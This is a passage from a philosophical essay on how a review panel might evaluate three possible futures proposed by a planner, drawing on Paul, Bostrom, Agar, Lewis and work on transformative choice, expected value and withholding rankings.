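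That lead is too small to rely on, since the 70 per cent is a guess. But the rule is still useful, because under it people should defer to a future self who has become more aware, provided that she hasn't also changed in a way that makes her a worse judge. Z's inhabitants have learned nothing and the edit has only made them content, so the rule gives their 99 no authority.

Y's inhabitants may rate it highly partly because they have discovered how much loneliness people used to hide, and partly because they can no longer bear to be alone. The first reason reflects greater awareness, but the second probably doesn't. The reviewers could ask the planner how much of the 90 comes from each, though the two may be hard to separate. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that their rule may rarely apply.

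The catch-all also explains how a cautious reviewer can be consistent even if she can't say what she is afraid of. She might rate the outcomes she can describe in Y at 80 on average, above X's 70, and still prefer X. With the same probabilities, that preference implies that she rates the catch-all below about 47.

The reviewers would find it hard to defend saying nothing about Y in any case. Paul holds that people can't evaluate some outcomes without knowing what they are like, but also that people can judge being eaten alive by sharks to be bad without having experienced it. Mosquera and Campbell (2020) argue that together these claims create an implausible break between outcomes people can evaluate and outcomes they can't. Suppose a version of Y made everyone feel all the pain within a mile, constantly and at full strength. The reviewers would reject it at once, although none of them knows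 what it is like. The planner could then weaken the sense in small steps until it was no stronger than noticing that a friend is upset. It would be odd if the reviewers could judge both ends of this series but say nothing about the middle.

Reviewers should still be careful about what they call horrible. The emergency workers who imagined living with a spinal injury expected a far worse life than injured people reported. Reviewers can more safely call being flooded with strangers' pain horrible, because pain is bad on almost any view. But a reviewer who is horrified by losing her privacy may understand too little of what Y would be like to judge it.

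### Bostrom and Agar on radically changed humans

Nick Bostrom thinks people should take futures like Y seriously because they can't fully appreciate them. In *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), he defines a posthuman as someone with at least one capacity, such as health, cognition or emotion, that greatly exceeds what anyone can now reach without new technology. He argues that some ways of being posthuman could be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for existing people.

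Bostrom's essay *Transhumanist Values* suggests that people may be as unable to understand what larger minds could enjoy as chimpanzees are to understand human pleasures such as philosophy or a good joke. Bostrom draws on David Lewis's theory that something is valuable to a person if she would want to want it once she was fully acquainted with it. On that theory, some of her values may concern things she can't currently appreciate. He also describes the change to a larger mind as gradual, with a person first enjoying better health, then a better memory, then music she couldn't have followed before. She could welcome each of the early steps by the standards she already has.

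This is a good argument for keeping the top of Y's range high, but not for raising the bottom, because a mind that can't imagine the best experiences presumably can't imagine the worst ones either. Bostrom claims only that *some* posthuman lives would be very good, but the reviewers have to judge a particular one. His use of Lewis's theory is also open to Rosati's objection that a person fully acquainted with both X and Y might have no stable viewpoint from which to want either.

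Nicholas Agar argues that people should judge possible futures from their present perspective. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that some experiences and ways of living may be properly valuable to members of one species but not to members of another. Humans can therefore prefer human friendships and achievements without claiming that these are the best in the universe. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate improvements but opposes radical ones. Agar thinks that people who had undergone a radical change might not want to reverse it, but that this wouldn't show they had been wise to undergo it.

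Agar's view supports X and explains why the reviewers needn't be impressed by 90 or 99. Its weakness is that people tend to favour whatever they are used to. In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check on this called the reversal test. Someone who objects to both increasing and reducing a trait should explain why its present level is about right. People already sense each other's feelings to some extent from faces and voices, so the test applies to a reviewer who wants neither more nor less of this ability.

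She might have one. Marriages, juries, poker and good manners all depend on people being able to hide some of what they feel, so a sudden change would disrupt them. That is a reason not to adopt Y overnight, but a weaker reason against letting the ability grow over several generations while people adjust their institutions.

The standpoint of people alive now also includes their prejudices. A panel from 1750 that rejected every future it found repellent would have rejected some of the moral progress made since. Brewer writes in a set of working notes that moral progress so far seems good, but that waving a wand to adopt one's own future values still seems unwise. Brewer distinguishes changes that correct factual mistakes from changes to what a person cares about most deeply, and points out that values can improve in general even if not every process that changes them deserves trust. Y might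 correct many mistakes about what other people feel, but whether this way of correcting them deserves trust depends partly on how the planner found it.

### Accepting a wide range and choosing anyway

The reviewers could accept that Y's value is very uncertain and still choose. They don't need an exact score, only whether *r* is above 55. This approach also avoids exaggerating their ignorance, since a range of 45.5 to 75.5 is more informative than no estimate.

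But when a range includes the threshold, the reviewer needs another way to choose. If she thinks every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, she would expect 50, which gives Y a total of 70, so X would win. If she expected 60 instead, Y would total 75 and win. She knows of no reason to prefer 50 to 60. She would choose X under a cautious rule that compares worst cases, because Y could total as little as 45, and Y under a hopeful rule that compares best cases.

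Z causes a different problem because its figures are exact. The planner can be very precise about people it has designed to be content, so a method that guards only against wide ranges gives no reason to reject Z's 99. The reviewers' rating of 5 rules Z out as long as present ratings get enough weight. Anyone who gave them only 20 per cent would choose Z, however cautious they were about wide ranges.

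### Judging only consent, suffering and rights

The reviewers could ask whether people would agree to the change, how much they would suffer and whether their rights would be safe, without considering what the worlds are like to live in. According to Villiger, several philosophers think people can often make a transformative choice rationally using only considerations that don't depend on what the experience feels like.

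The clearest reason for rejecting Z is that the edit would apply to people who had refused it, and afterwards they couldn't object. It would also make rights hard to protect, since courts and newspapers rely on people complaining, and someone content with anything wouldn't complain about being unjustly imprisoned.

The reviewers can also ask how the plan would affect people who decline the new sense. Their feelings would still be exposed to everyone who accepted it, so refusing wouldn't protect their privacy. The reviewers can see this without knowing what the sense is like, and they could send the plan back and ask for a version in which people can shield their feelings.

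The three standards can conflict, however. Z is the best of the three worlds if only suffering counts, and X is the worst if Y's inhabitants really do notice and relieve more distress. Consent is no simpler to apply, because the children born into each world can't give it. If every living adult freely chose Z, an objection based on their consent would disappear, but most of the reviewers would presumably still give Z a 5.

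If a voluntary version of Y with proper shielding passed every test, reviewers couldn't use this approach to tell whether it was better than X. The difference might lie almost entirely in what the two lives are like. As with parenthood, what people can't assess might outweigh what they can. These unknowns would hardly justify slavery, but once both worlds are free of serious wrongs, they could easily determine which is better.

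### Withholding a ranking

The reviewers could instead rank X above Z and decline to rank Y against X. With equal weights, this is the most accurate report of what they know. Declining to rank X and Y is different from calling them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly improved X would be better than Y, but reviewers who decline to rank the two would find the improved X no easier to rank against Y.

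Withholding a ranking still has consequences, because some world will come about whatever the panel reports. If the country stays roughly as it is when the panel can't agree, X is the default. That default has some merit when people can move from X to Y later but would probably not want to move back. Suppose more research would show that *r* is 80 or 20, with equal probability, so that Y's total is 85 or 55 respectively.

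Choosing Y now: 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 55 = 70

Choosing X now, and moving to Y if the research favours it: 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 72.5 = 78.75

Waiting is worth 8.75 points here, minus whatever people lose by living in X in the meantime. This assumes researchers can tell 80 from 20. Giving a temporary version of the sense to a few hundred volunteers who lived together for a month might show whether people found it overwhelming, but not how it affects those who grow up with it. If no safe study could narrow the range, waiting would not have this advantage, and each further delay would mean choosing X without anyone having defended that choice.

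The default may also not be X. If automated systems were already introducing Y in small steps unless someone objected, a panel that withheld its ranking would in effect approve Y. If Z were introduced the same way, a panel that refused to rank anything would let Z through, even though its members rate it at 5. The panel therefore has to decide in advance what happens when it can't rank two plans, and it shouldn't leave that decision to the planner.
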